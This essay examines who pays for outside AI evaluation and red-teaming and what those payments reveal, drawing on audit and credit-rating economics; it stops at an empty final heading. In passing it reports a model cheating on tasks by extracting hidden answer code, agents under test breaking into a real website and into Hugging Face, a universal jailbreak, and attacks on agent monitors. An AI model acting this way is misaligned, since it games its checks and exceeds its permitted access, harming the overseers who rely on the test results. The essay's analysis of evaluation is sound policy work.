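# Who pays for outside AI evaluation and red-teaming, and what the payments show about its value

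## What outside AI evaluation is, and who takes part in it

Third-party evaluation of artificial intelligence is the testing or review of an AI system by an organisation that neither built the system nor belongs to its developer. It developed around the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers run their own safety tests before a release and also give selected outsiders early access to a model, internal documents, or both. The practice is recent. METR, a non-profit evaluator, lists its evaluations in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, and the earliest, of GPT-4 and Claude, dates from March 2023.

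Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that a developer cannot foresee every risk of what it builds, and that its interest in releasing a product can colour its judgement of whether the precautions are good enough. They add that publishing more information would not solve the problem, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Outside experts therefore need access that only the developer can grant. As a result, the company under test usually has a large say in who evaluates it, what they see and when, and in many cases it also pays them.

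### Kinds of work

People use the term "evaluation" loosely. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses it for one particular test, and uses "assessment" for a broader judgement that may draw on tests, documents and interviews. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses a system or the organisation operating it, which covers several quite different services.

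The simplest kind of outside evaluation is a capability test. In June 2026 METR tried to measure the length of software task, in hours of human work, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 if it counts as success, and considered neither figure a robust measurement. METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, so the outside measurement itself contributed little to the conclusion.

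Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system or its safeguards to find failures before others do. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, attacked GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that drew forbidden hacking content from the model across the malicious queries OpenAI had provided. According to OpenAI, the testers then used the company's coding agent to build a tool that kept the attack going over many turns. Red-teamers can also attack a company's internal defences. In 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and later a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities.

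In a methodology review, an outside reviewer reads how the developer ran its tests and recommends changes, without running any tests. OpenAI commissioned such reviews before it released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, because few organisations outside the big laboratories have the infrastructure to repeat the experiments. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges that a reviewer working from documents cannot catch errors that appear only when the tests run.

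Expert probing draws on specialists' judgement. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI invited a panel of experts to try their own biological scenarios on a version of the model that answers any request, however harmful. The experts scored how much the answers would help someone like themselves compared with a novice. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes this from red-teaming, which stress-tests specific safeguards. Expert probing is close to what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation, where outsiders mainly fill gaps in the developer's own expertise rather than check its claims. A company buying that kind of help cares more about the outsiders' skill than their independence.

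An audit checks a system or company against a stated standard or claim and ends in a reported conclusion. Brundage and colleagues argue that AI has had little auditing of this kind so far. They propose four levels of assurance, place the best current practice at the lowest, and consider the top two infeasible today. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* may be the closest thing to an audit finding. Anthropic had argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, and METR judged that the company's report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR's judgment was about the argument, so the risk may still be low.

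### The suppliers

METR and SecureBio are both non-profits. METR is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free model access from them. SecureBio specialises in biological risk and is a registered charity under US tax law. It asks some for-profit firms to cover the cost of an assessment and charges nothing for other assessments, and it has committed to disclosing in its public reports which ones were paid for.

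Apollo Research tests mainly for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. It used to operate under a non-profit sponsor. In January 2026 it announced that it was moving into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. Apollo Research (2026) also reported venture investment and a separate team building tools to monitor AI agents. That team is looking first for customers at the frontier of AI agent development or use, so some of them could be companies whose models Apollo evaluates. Irregular, a cybersecurity firm, sets models hacking exercises in simulated networks. In July 2026 it told OpenAI that a misconfigured test environment had let models reach the internet, where one of them broke into a real website whose address happened to match the fictional target's (OpenAI, 2026).

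Large consultancies such as Accenture, a publicly traded company, sell AI testing and risk work among many other services. Security tool vendors sell software that generates attacks automatically. A customer who runs such a tool in-house buys the vendor's software without getting an outsider's judgement.

Governments have their own testers. The UK has AISI, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Government bodies can also be customers and funders. UK AISI, for example, is one of METR's donors.

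### Four roles

The question of who pays is complicated because an engagement involves at least four roles besides the evaluator's: the party evaluated; the buyer, who commissions the work, chooses the evaluator and sets the terms; the payer, who bears the cost; and the user, who acts on the result. Accountants have long made similar distinctions. One example is ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work outside ordinary financial audits. Under this standard, the party that commissions an engagement can be a regulator, a third party or the organisation under examination, according to *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, an article by the AI audit firm BABL AI.

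One organisation can hold several of these roles at once:

| Engagement | Party evaluated | Buyer | Payer | Main user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert probing of GPT-5 | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| METR's review of the gpt-oss tests | OpenAI | OpenAI | METR's donors | OpenAI, later the public |
| UK AISI's attack on GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | UK government, with OpenAI's cooperation | UK taxpayers | OpenAI and the UK government |
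| METR's tests of DeepSeek and Qwen models | The models' Chinese developers | METR | METR's donors | The public |

When one company fills the first three roles, the arrangement is developer-pays. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in credits for its models, though some decline the payment. It states that payment never depends on the result. Credits are payment in kind, as are workspace and privileged access.

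Even an evaluator that refuses a developer's money needs the developer's permission to test a closed model before release. METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, yet it marks twelve of the fifteen on its list as partnerships with the developer. The three without company involvement all concern DeepSeek or Qwen models, which anyone can download.

### One engagement from start to finish

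METR's review of the gpt-oss tests is unusually well documented in public. OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious actor could download the model and train it further to reach "High" capability in biology or hacking, as defined in the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's researchers tried to do this themselves, and METR was one of the outside organisations that reviewed their methods.

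The engagement began with a non-disclosure agreement that also required METR to get OpenAI's approval before publishing anything. Evaluators also take their own precautions at this stage. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by codename.

OpenAI also set the scope. A recommendation qualified if it proposed additional tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous capabilities, was relevant to catastrophic risk, and was feasible within 14 business days with obtainable data. An earlier version of the guidelines had also included safeguards. The terms directed the review at test methods and excluded the release itself, and METR (2025) did not assess whether releasing the model was a good idea. Setting the scope was the first point at which the engagement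 could gain or lose influence over a decision, and it happened before METR had read any of the material.

The reviewers then received a draft paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from an earlier model that OpenAI had put through the same treatment. They met OpenAI's researchers to ask questions. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them marked high-urgency, which went to both the researchers and OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI had not yet run the experiments on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, and the Frontier Model Forum observes that methodology reviews are most valuable while designs can still change.

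OpenAI had the recommendations when it ran those experiments. It reported adopting nine of the 17 and gave METR its reasons for rejecting the others. METR counted eight as adopted and one as partly addressed. The substantial changes included correcting a biology test that had overstated performance, rerunning all the models on it, and adding training data made of laboratory protocols with deliberate errors. In the partly addressed recommendation, METR asked for clear criteria for calling a model "High". OpenAI first described a holistic process and later mentioned internal thresholds fixed in advance, but it did not share them, so METR could improve the measurements without learning what result would have counted as dangerous.

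METR's summary came out last, in October 2025, after OpenAI had reviewed it. OpenAI had already released the model in August. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one reference to an early draft, but it did not change its conclusions. A summary published at that stage can inform customers, governments and the next round of testing, but it comes too late to influence the release it describes.

An engagement based on hands-on testing follows much the same path, except that evaluators get access to a near-final model instead of documents. The time between findings and launch can be very short. For GPT-5, METR sent OpenAI an interim report on 1 August 2025, according to a comment by Sato, a METR staff member, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. Apollo Research argues that this kind of testing starts too late. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform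 for sharing AI models. In Apollo's view, the problem arose so early in development that no test of a finished model could have caught it. Apollo therefore wants embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Apollo has an interest in this proposal because it would be a natural supplier of such evaluators, but its point about timing holds no matter who does the evaluation.

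### What counts as changing a decision

Outside findings can alter what a developer does to very different degrees. From the largest effect to the smallest:

1. **Release stopped or delayed.** The developer withholds a model or postpones its launch because of the finding.
2. **Safeguard changed.** The release goes ahead with different protections, such as a new filter, closer monitoring or further training. In OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, the company credits testing by UK AISI and CAISI with "concrete improvements in our systems".
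3. **Risk claim rewritten.** The model stays the same, but the developer revises what it tells others about the danger, for instance in a risk report or in the system card, the document it publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 in a version dated 11 February 2026, then received a revised document on 3 March, and METR (2026) expected the public text to follow the revision.
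4. **Test method changed.** The developer measures differently, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This can feed into a later decision, or into none.
5. **No visible effect.**

An effect belongs on the scale only if the finding helped to cause it. A fix that engineers had already scheduled does not qualify, and a revision that follows a review may have had other causes. Outsiders can rarely check what caused a change, so they depend on what the developer or the evaluator chooses to report. The bottom rung is the hardest to interpret because it includes work that everyone ignored, changes made privately, and reassuring results on models that the developer would have held back if the results had been bad.

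Developers, donors and governments all fund this work, and developers also provide free access and staff time. A developer might do this because it acts on the findings, but it might also want customers and regulators to see that outsiders have tested its models. Do these payments show that the work has any effect?

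## What a purchase can reveal about value: the economic theory

There is a good case that a developer's payments for outside testing show that the testing is valuable to it. Companies seldom go on paying for work that is useless to them, and a developer knows better than anyone else which questions about its model its own staff cannot answer. Besides paying the fee, the developer has to give outsiders access to an unreleased model and take engineers off other work to support them. If it does this for one release after another, it presumably gets something in return.

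The history of financial auditing fits this argument. In *The Demand for Audit in Private Firms*, Dedman, Kausar and Lennox (2013) cite research that traces voluntary audits of British businesses to the fourteenth century, some 500 years before the law required them. They also cite Chow's study of 165 American companies from 1926, when audits were voluntary for public companies. Of the companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange, 79% had an audit, as did 48% of those traded over the counter. The audited companies were larger, deeper in debt, and had more loan conditions tied to accounting figures. Dedman and colleagues followed 6,274 private British companies that became exempt from compulsory audits in 2004. Riskier companies and those that wanted to raise capital were more likely to keep buying audits.

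So buyers seem to pay when they have something to gain, but the payment alone doesn't show whether that gain is decision value or signalling value. An audit has decision value if it uncovers an error and managers or lenders act on it. It has signalling value if lenders charge less merely because the company agreed to an audit.

### What a test result is worth

Decision theorists define the value of information as the benefit of learning something before making a choice. According to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, common measures include the expected monetary benefit and the most a decision-maker should pay for it. A Stanford University teaching slide, *Value-of-Information*, states the main consequence: "There is no value-of-information if you will not change your decision."

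In an illustrative example, a model has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw, and releasing a flawed model causes $200 million of harm. A fix costs $15 million and always works. A test catches 80% of flaws and never raises a false alarm.

Suppose the decision-maker counts all of the harm, as society would. Without the test, releasing the model unfixed has an expected cost of $20 million (10% of $200 million), so it is better to apply the $15 million fix as a precaution. With the test, there is an 8% chance of finding a flaw, so fixing the flaws it finds has an expected cost of $1.2 million (8% of $15 million). In the other 92% of cases, the test finds nothing, and the probability of a flaw falls to about 2.2%. The expected harm is then about $4.3 million, which is less than the cost of the fix, so it is better to release the model unfixed. Across all cases, missed flaws add an expected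 $4 million (2% of $200 million). The total expected cost is $5.2 million with the test and $15 million without it, so the test is worth $9.8 million to society before subtracting the cost of running it. Here the gain comes from safely skipping a precaution that would usually have been unnecessary.

Now suppose the developer bears only a quarter of the harm, because the rest falls on people who cannot recover their losses from it. A flaw then costs the developer $50 million. Without the test, it releases the model unfixed, at an expected cost of $5 million. With the test, it expects to spend $1.2 million fixing the flaws it finds and $1 million on its share of the harm from those it misses, so the test is worth $2.8 million to it.

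A developer that bears 5% of the harm loses only $10 million if the model is flawed. The fix costs $15 million, so the developer would release the model even if it knew the flaw was there.

| Share of harm borne | Best choice without the test | Best choice with the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (society) | Fix: $15m | Fix if the test finds a flaw: $5.2m | $9.8m |
| 25% | Release unfixed: $5m | Fix if the test finds a flaw: $2.2m | $2.8m |
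| 5% | Release unfixed: $1m | Release unfixed: $1m | $0 |

With these numbers the cut-off is 7.5%, where the developer's share of $200 million equals the price of the fix. Below that share, even a perfect test would have no decision value for the developer. The developer might still buy one if customers like to see that outsiders have tested the model. It could pay a million dollars for the test, announce that the test took place, and release the model whatever the result.

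A company must be able to act on a finding as well as want to. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, model a firm that has deployed an AI agent and can pay people to rate its performance. If the firm has no capacity for repairs, or has fixed its repair schedule in advance, the ratings are worth nothing to it, however accurate they are. If it can repair one of two faults, the value of learning which is worse is the difference between them. Zhang and Esposito conclude that nobody can judge an evaluation budget separately from the repair budget. This matters for tests of nearly finished models, such as METR's tests of GPT-5, because a developer that learns of a problem late can only make a quick fix or postpone the release.

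The model also implies how often a firm should buy evaluations if it uses the results. Under simplifying assumptions, the best interval between evaluations is √(2*c*/*κq*), where *c* is the cost of one round, *κ* measures how much the firm loses by misjudging the agent, and *q* is how fast the agent's reliability drifts. If the drift is four times as fast, the firm should evaluate twice as often. Zhang and Esposito estimated the drift for an AI agent that conducts job interviews. After about five weeks, the uncertainty had grown as large as the biggest difference they had seen between versions, although they consider this estimate imprecise. A firm that buys repeatedly may therefore simply be replacing results that are no longer informative.

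*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) applies the same logic to safety tests. It advises designers to first identify the decision the test will inform, then work out which dangerous capabilities matter to that decision and set a threshold for each. METR asked for criteria of this kind in the gpt-oss review.

### Other reasons to buy

Feldman and March (1981) observed that organisations systematically gather more information than they use and still ask for more. They attributed this to social norms that make using information highly symbolic. An AI company might commission an evaluation because responsible companies are supposed to, without anyone having thought about what to do with the report. At least five other, more specific motives are possible, and each leaves different evidence.

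**Signalling.** A change in British law allowed researchers to measure the signalling motive separately. Lennox and Pittman (2011), in *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits*, studied small private companies that had to have an audit in 2003 but could opt out in 2004. Of 5,139 companies, 3,440 (67%) kept the audit, according to Lennox's article *Voluntary Versus Mandatory Audits* for ISCA, a Singapore accountancy body. Auditors checked these companies in both years, so the assurance had not changed, yet their credit ratings improved. Lennox and Pittman attribute the improvement to the signal the companies sent by choosing an audit they could have refused. The companies that opted out received worse ratings, which could reflect both the bad signal and the loss of assurance.

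A developer with this motive would pick an evaluator whose name outsiders recognise, publicise the work around a launch, and have little use for findings it cannot publish. This isn't necessarily bad for society. Brundage and colleagues argue that without credible audits, careless developers can make the same safety claims as careful ones at lower cost. A signal helps customers tell the two apart if it is harder for careless developers to obtain.

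**Legal compliance.** A buyer whose only reason to buy is a rule should stop buying when the rule is removed and, until then, choose the cheapest service that satisfies it. Both happened in Britain, where a higher threshold exempted some companies from compulsory audits. Accountancy Age's *Audit threshold rise costs firms £360m* reported that the number of audited accounts filed fell by 89,000 for the 2004 financial year. In Lennox and Pittman's sample, companies that dropped their audits had paid an average of £4,270 in the last compulsory year, compared with £5,680 for those that kept them. The difference remained significant after controlling for size and other factors.

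Rules can also keep demand high for poor-quality work. Jeon and Lovo (2013), in *Credit Rating Industry*, describe Partnoy's view that rating agencies, which grade the risk that a borrower will default, in effect sell "regulatory licenses". Some financial institutions are allowed to hold only highly rated bonds, so a good rating is valuable to the borrower even if it contains no information.

**Liability defence.** Brundage and colleagues list evidence for use in court among the benefits of an audit to a developer. A company that buys for this reason would want a recognised procedure and clear records, and would spend more where lawsuits are likely. It might also narrow the audit's scope, because a written warning that it ignored could later help a plaintiff, so its lawyers may prefer that nobody write one. The Stanford slide's principle that free information cannot make a decision-maker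 worse off does not rule this out, because it applies to someone choosing alone.

A developer may buy outside evaluation because it lacks specialists in, say, virology or industrial control systems. Work bought for this reason has real decision value. Such a developer would ask for help early, share a lot of detail, accept a private report, and let its technical staff choose the evaluator. It would stop buying once it had hired its own experts.

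**Customer demands.** *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluation scores as stand-ins for qualities that customers cannot assess themselves. Economists call a product with such qualities a credence good. Car repair is an example, since most drivers cannot tell whether they needed the new part. If customer demand is the reason for the purchase, evaluations should follow sales, come in whatever format procurement departments request, and cover the products those customers buy. An internal research model would get little evaluation. The evaluation can still have decision value, but the customer makes the decision.

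A single purchase can serve several of these motives, and people within one company may disagree about which matters. A safety team may want the findings while the communications team wants the announcement.

### How far a purchase should change an observer's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much an outsider can learn from all this. Consider two possibilities: an evaluation service is useful, meaning that its results change decisions, or it is merely reputational. An observer begins by thinking them equally likely. Suppose developers buy useful services with probability 0.9 and merely reputational ones with probability 0.8. These numbers are illustrative, like all the others in this part. After seeing a purchase, the observer should believe that the service is useful with probability

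0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%.

The purchase was likely either way, so it moves the belief by only three percentage points. Now suppose the developer rehires an evaluator after that evaluator has published an adverse finding about it. A developer that wants the findings might do this with probability 0.6, and one that wants only the reputation with probability 0.1. Starting again from even odds, the observer's belief rises to

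0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1) ≈ 86%.

Rehiring is much stronger evidence of usefulness than a simple purchase, even though a useful service is less likely to be rehired than bought. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely the developer is to act that way if the service is useful than if it is not. That ratio is six to one for rehiring and nine to eight for a simple purchase. If the developer could have rehired the evaluator but did not, the probability that the service is useful falls to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.9), or about 31%.

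Someone who thinks purchases are informative could reject the figure of 0.8. If developers bought merely reputational services only 30% of the time, a purchase would raise the belief to 75%. The disagreement is therefore about how often developers would pay for an evaluation whose result made no difference to them. The British audit study suggests that reputation alone can bring a buyer a financial benefit, which supports a high figure.

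Five purchases would raise the belief to 64% if each were independent evidence, but the motive behind the first purchase usually drives the later ones too, so the real increase is smaller. Continued payment is good evidence that a developer hasn't simply made a mistake, but it doesn't show much about what the developer is getting.

### Certificates without information

So far we have assumed that the evaluator is honest and considered only uncertainty about the buyer. Payment can also affect what evaluators choose to reveal. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, studied a certifier that learns the quality of sellers' products and decides how much to tell buyers. In some markets, a certifier without competitors does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimum standard, and it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

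Suppose AI models are worth anything from nothing to $100 million to customers, with every value equally likely, and only a model's developer knows its value. A certifier gives a certificate to every developer that pays. Customers assume that any model without a certificate is worthless and offer nothing for it. For a certified model, they offer the average value, $50 million. Every developer, even one with an excellent model, is therefore willing to pay almost $50 million for a certificate, because its model would sell for nothing without one. The certifier can charge that much even though customers learn nothing about a model's value from its certificate.

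Lizzeri's result depends on quality being fixed. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that when producers must invest to improve quality, a certifier has to reveal some information to give them a reason to invest. *Strategic certification and provision of quality* (2001) finds that a certifier increases the incentive to make good products, but quality stays lower than it would be if buyers were fully informed. AI developers choose how much to invest in safety, so these models fit them better than Lizzeri's. His model still shows that an evaluation isn't necessarily informative just because everyone pays a lot for it.

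Real certifiers often reveal little. *Coarse Grades* gives the example of Underwriters Laboratory, a product-testing organisation. Such certifiers typically award a pass or fail and keep the exact test results confidential. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance meets a standard for low energy use, whereas the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives the actual consumption. A system card that names an outside evaluator but omits the findings gives readers even less information than a pass mark, because they don't know whether the model passed.

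### How buyer choice selects for leniency

Credit ratings are the best-known case of certifiers paid by the party they judge. Rating agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. In the early 1970s they began charging the companies that issue the bonds, partly because photocopiers had made it easy for investors to read the ratings without subscribing. Under the new arrangement, as Jeon and Lovo describe it, the issuer paid one fee to learn its likely rating and a second to have the agency deliver it. An issuer that disliked the likely rating could stop there, and investors would never know.

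This is evaluator shopping, and it can mislead outsiders even if every evaluator is honest. If a test misses 20% of flaws, as in the earlier example, a developer with a flawed model has a 20% chance of getting a clean report from one evaluator. If it commissions three evaluators whose errors are independent and publishes only the best report, its chance of getting at least one clean report rises to 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. Jeon and Lovo cite models in which truthful agencies produce inflated published ratings in this way, and the problem is worse for more complex products, because honest assessments of them differ more. Advanced AI models are complex enough for this to be a concern, as METR's widely differing estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol illustrate.

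Evaluators may also adapt to what buyers want. Lee and Schantl (2017) explain that companies can see a rating privately before deciding whether to buy it, which gives agencies an incentive to inflate ratings for more fees. According to Jeon and Lovo, the model by Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro shows that inflation is likely when issuers can suppress bad ratings and agencies earn more from ratings that issuers publish. The model also includes naive investors, who pay extra for a high rating without considering its accuracy. The more such investors there are, the less an agency gains from accuracy. The equivalent in the AI market would be customers who are reassured by the phrase "externally tested" and never look at what the testers found.

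Competition between evaluators can lead to full disclosure in Lizzeri's model, but Camanho, Deb and Liu (2010), in *Credit Rating and Competition*, find that competing agencies are more prone to inflate ratings than a monopolist. Lizzeri assumes that a certifier can commit to a disclosure policy before it sees the product, whereas an agency in Camanho and colleagues' model weighs today's fee against its reputation. AI evaluators are closer to the second situation unless a contract or a rule binds them in advance, so simply adding more of them could make it easier for developers to shop for a favorable evaluation.

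### When reputation keeps evaluators honest

An evaluator that approves bad products will eventually lose the trust that made its approval valuable. Jeon and Lovo find that this threat can keep ratings truthful, but only under certain conditions. It is doubtful that all of these conditions hold for AI.

The evaluator must not earn much more from favorable results than from unfavorable ones. OpenAI states that its payments never depend on the result, which removes the most direct form of the problem. But the result could still affect whether the developer hires the evaluator again, which matters most to an evaluator that gets much of its income from a few developers. In one model that Jeon and Lovo discuss, a rating agency that depends heavily on rating fees builds a strong reputation for honesty and then finds it profitable to become lax.

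The evaluator's measurements must also be fairly reliable. An evaluator that doubts its evidence and wants to look accurate will tend to say what everyone already expects. If most people think a new model is safe, such an evaluator has a reason not to report an ambiguous warning sign.

New evaluators face a further difficulty, because a reputation for accuracy comes from predictions that people can check. Jeon and Lovo describe a rating agency that has a limited time to prove itself. If it gives a project a bad rating, investors don't fund the project, and nobody finds out whether the agency was right. Similarly, if an evaluator persuaded a developer to withhold a dangerous model, nobody would find out whether the evaluator was right. An evaluator that approves models can point to the ones that caused no trouble, but that would be weak evidence of accuracy when the risks are catastrophic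 but rare.

Finally, an evaluator can have one reputation among developers and another among the public. Developers know much more about their models than the public does, so they can tell when an evaluator has gone easy on them. Jeon and Lovo cite a model by Frenkel in which an agency becomes known among issuers for leniency while investors continue to trust it. The AI market seems well suited to this kind of private reputation because it has a few large developers as repeat customers. The theory shows only that the incentive exists, not how large its effects are in practice. Researchers have measured such effects in other industries where the inspected party paid.

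### Why weak demand does not prove low value

Developers can also spend little on valuable evaluation, so a refusal to buy a test does not show that the test is poor. The developer in the earlier example bears a quarter of the harm. Without the test, it releases the model unfixed, and the total expected cost to everyone is $20 million. With the test, that total falls to $5.2 million. The test therefore saves $14.8 million, but the developer gets only $2.8 million of that. If the test costs $5 million, the developer will refuse to buy it, even though it would be worth almost three times its price to everyone together.

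The developer that bears 5% of the harm would not act on a test's results, so the test would be worth nothing to it. If no one else saw the results, the test would be worth nothing to the public either. If courts made the same developer bear a quarter of the harm, it would begin to fix the flaws it found, and the same test would be worth $2.8 million to it. Low demand can therefore reflect low liability rather than a poor test. It can equally reflect a shortage of engineers to make repairs, as in Zhang and Esposito's model.

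Economists have long applied this reasoning to financial audits. Dedman and colleagues explain that creditors, employees and the government all benefit from reliable accounts, and that companies may not fully consider those benefits when they decide whether to buy an audit. We can't expect the beneficiaries to pay for it either, just as the investors who photocopied rating books valued the ratings but each preferred that someone else pay. Outsiders may have an even larger stake in AI evaluation. Brundage and colleagues note that an evaluator that works with several developers can pass on what it learns from one to the others, a benefit that no single developer has much reason to pay for.

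Governments can respond by making evaluation compulsory, but purchases then provide less evidence of its value. Lennox points out that when every company must have an audit, lenders can no longer learn anything from which companies chose one. Likewise, if the law requires a developer to buy AI evaluation, the purchase shows only that the developer obeys the law. Lennox also thinks that the argument for compulsion fails where few people benefit without paying, as in a small firm whose owners and bank can ask for the accounts. That exception is unlikely to cover an AI model with millions of users.

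### Observations that would separate the two kinds of value

Total spending is thus a poor guide in either direction. More specific behaviour is a better one. Each of the following would be considerably more likely if a developer uses the results than if it mainly wants others to see that an evaluation took place:

- The developer rehires an evaluator that has published an adverse finding about it, although milder evaluators with good names are available.
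- Before the test, it writes down which results would make it delay, fix or cancel a release, and afterwards it does what it wrote.
- It pays for evaluations that it never advertises. Outsiders will rarely see these unless the evaluator discloses them.
- It commissions the work while the design can still change, and keeps time and engineers free for repairs.
- Its spending rises with the potential harm and with the speed at which its systems change, including systems that only its own staff use.

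## What AI developers pay for

AI developers publish little about what they spend on outside evaluation, and the public figures mix several kinds of spending. A fee buys a particular piece of work. Payment in kind lets an evaluator use something the developer already has, such as computing power. An investment builds up a supplier or buys a share of its future profits, and an acquisition buys the supplier itself. Fees are the closest of these to the purchases that economic theory describes, but most fees are secret, and nearly all the large public figures are investments.

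### OpenAI's offer to its assessors

In November 2025 OpenAI described its policy of offering every outside assessor money, credits or both, regardless of the results, though some assessors decline payment on principle. OpenAI said it does this because the field should be "well-funded and sustainable".

Because OpenAI offers to pay every assessor, a payment shows only that the assessor took part and accepted the money, not that OpenAI found the work useful. The amounts might reveal more, but the terms of OpenAI's agreements with assessors are confidential.

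OpenAI says it uses outsiders partly to "protect against blind spots", which has decision value if the company acts on what it learns. It also wants to "foster trust in the depth of our capability evaluations", which has signalling value. Wanting both isn't suspicious, but a single payment for both doesn't show how much OpenAI would pay for either alone.

Credits are harder to interpret than cash, and evaluators can't use them to pay salaries. Suppose a developer gives an evaluator credits with a list price of $1 million, and the computing costs the developer $300,000. If the developer has spare capacity, it gives up $300,000. If its chips are already fully used, it has to turn away paying customers and gives up about $1 million. The evaluator might have been willing to spend only $100,000 of its own money on the same access. Adding the list price of credits to cash payments would therefore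 give a misleading total.

### Evaluators with other sources of income

METR accepts free tokens, the units of text by which providers measure use, from AI developers but refuses their cash. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and reports that these companies have also given it model access and tokens. METR calls the free tokens "significant" and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Its first large institutional funding came from the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, and its other donors include individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and foundations such as Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation.

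METR's rules on donations have become stricter. In an older fundraising post on the Effective Altruism Forum, METR was open to donations from employees of AI labs if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. It now refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, including any made at their direction. METR also listed free model access among its conflicting incentives in the older post, and it still receives that access. A developer that withdrew it would disrupt METR's general research as well as the next evaluation. METR could buy some of the tokens for released models at list price, but it can't buy access to an unreleased model anywhere else.

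Refusing fees can make it harder for an evaluator to hire. METR assesses safety arguments that depend on details of how developers trained a model, so it needs researchers whom the developers would also like to hire. In the same post, it wrote that fundraising limited its recruiting to some degree, especially as AI companies raised their pay. Developers might therefore want more evaluations than METR has the staff to do, so the number it completes is a poor measure of demand.

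Even if METR charges nothing, a developer that works with it gives up tokens and staff time, shares confidential information, and risks an unwelcome public finding. The developer presumably expects to gain more than it gives up. But nobody outside can put a figure on what it gives up, so the absence of a fee doesn't mean that the developer gives up little, or that it values the work highly.

Other evaluators combine several sources of income. SecureBio asks some firms to cover the cost of an assessment. This gives slightly better evidence of value, because a firm that agrees must think the assessment is worth at least that much, for whatever reason. The fee doesn't show whether the firm values it far more highly. Apollo Research has venture investors and a product business alongside its evaluations, and the share of its income that comes from developers is not public.

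FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies weaknesses in advanced AI systems, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* that it had secured more than $30 million from several funders. It planned to use some of the money to expand its workshop series for researchers, so the figure overstates what it can spend on testing. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* describes philanthropic support for assessments as "unpredictable and insufficient". The article proposes a common fund paid for by developers, so its description may be one-sided, but METR's recruiting difficulties support it.

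### Irregular's customers and investors

Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, has AI developers as paying customers. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had hired it to test how people might use their models for cyberattacks or fraud, and to recommend ways to prevent this. Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) also lists Meta as a customer.

The only public information about Irregular's revenue is vague and comes from interested parties. Irregular (2025) announced "millions in annual revenue" in a funding-round press release. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular* gives much the same description, but Sequoia led the round, so this is not independent confirmation. SecurityWeek's *Irregular Raises $80 Million for AI Security Testing Lab* attributes the figure to the company. It is also unclear how much of the revenue comes from the big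 AI developers.

More is known about the investment in Irregular, which had raised $80 million by September 2025. According to CTech, Sequoia put in $30 million first, and a second round of about $50 million followed within weeks. An unnamed source close to the deal told Brandom (2025) that the company's valuation was $450 million. A year later, it was raising money at a valuation of $1.5 billion. Gilad (2026), in a Hebrew article for Globes, named the venture firms Thrive Capital and Greenoaks as the lead investors.

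If "millions" means less than $10 million, the $80 million was more than eight times Irregular's annual revenue, so investors were paying mostly for future sales. Sequoia expected many of those sales to come from outside the AI labs. It said that AI adoption was still early beyond large or cloud-native companies, and that Irregular was building the tools such organisations would need. A high valuation can reflect those expected sales even if AI developers never spend much more on pre-release testing.

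The same newspaper reported the 2026 fundraising a day after publishing *Israel's Irregular at center of tech giants' hacking storm* (2026), in which the company's co-founder Omer Nevo discussed its role in incidents involving its customers' models. If the reported valuation is right, investors did not expect those incidents to ruin the business. They may have thought that Irregular's work was good despite the failures, but they may equally have thought that frightened companies would spend more on security, or that customers had few other suppliers.

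### The Accenture agreement

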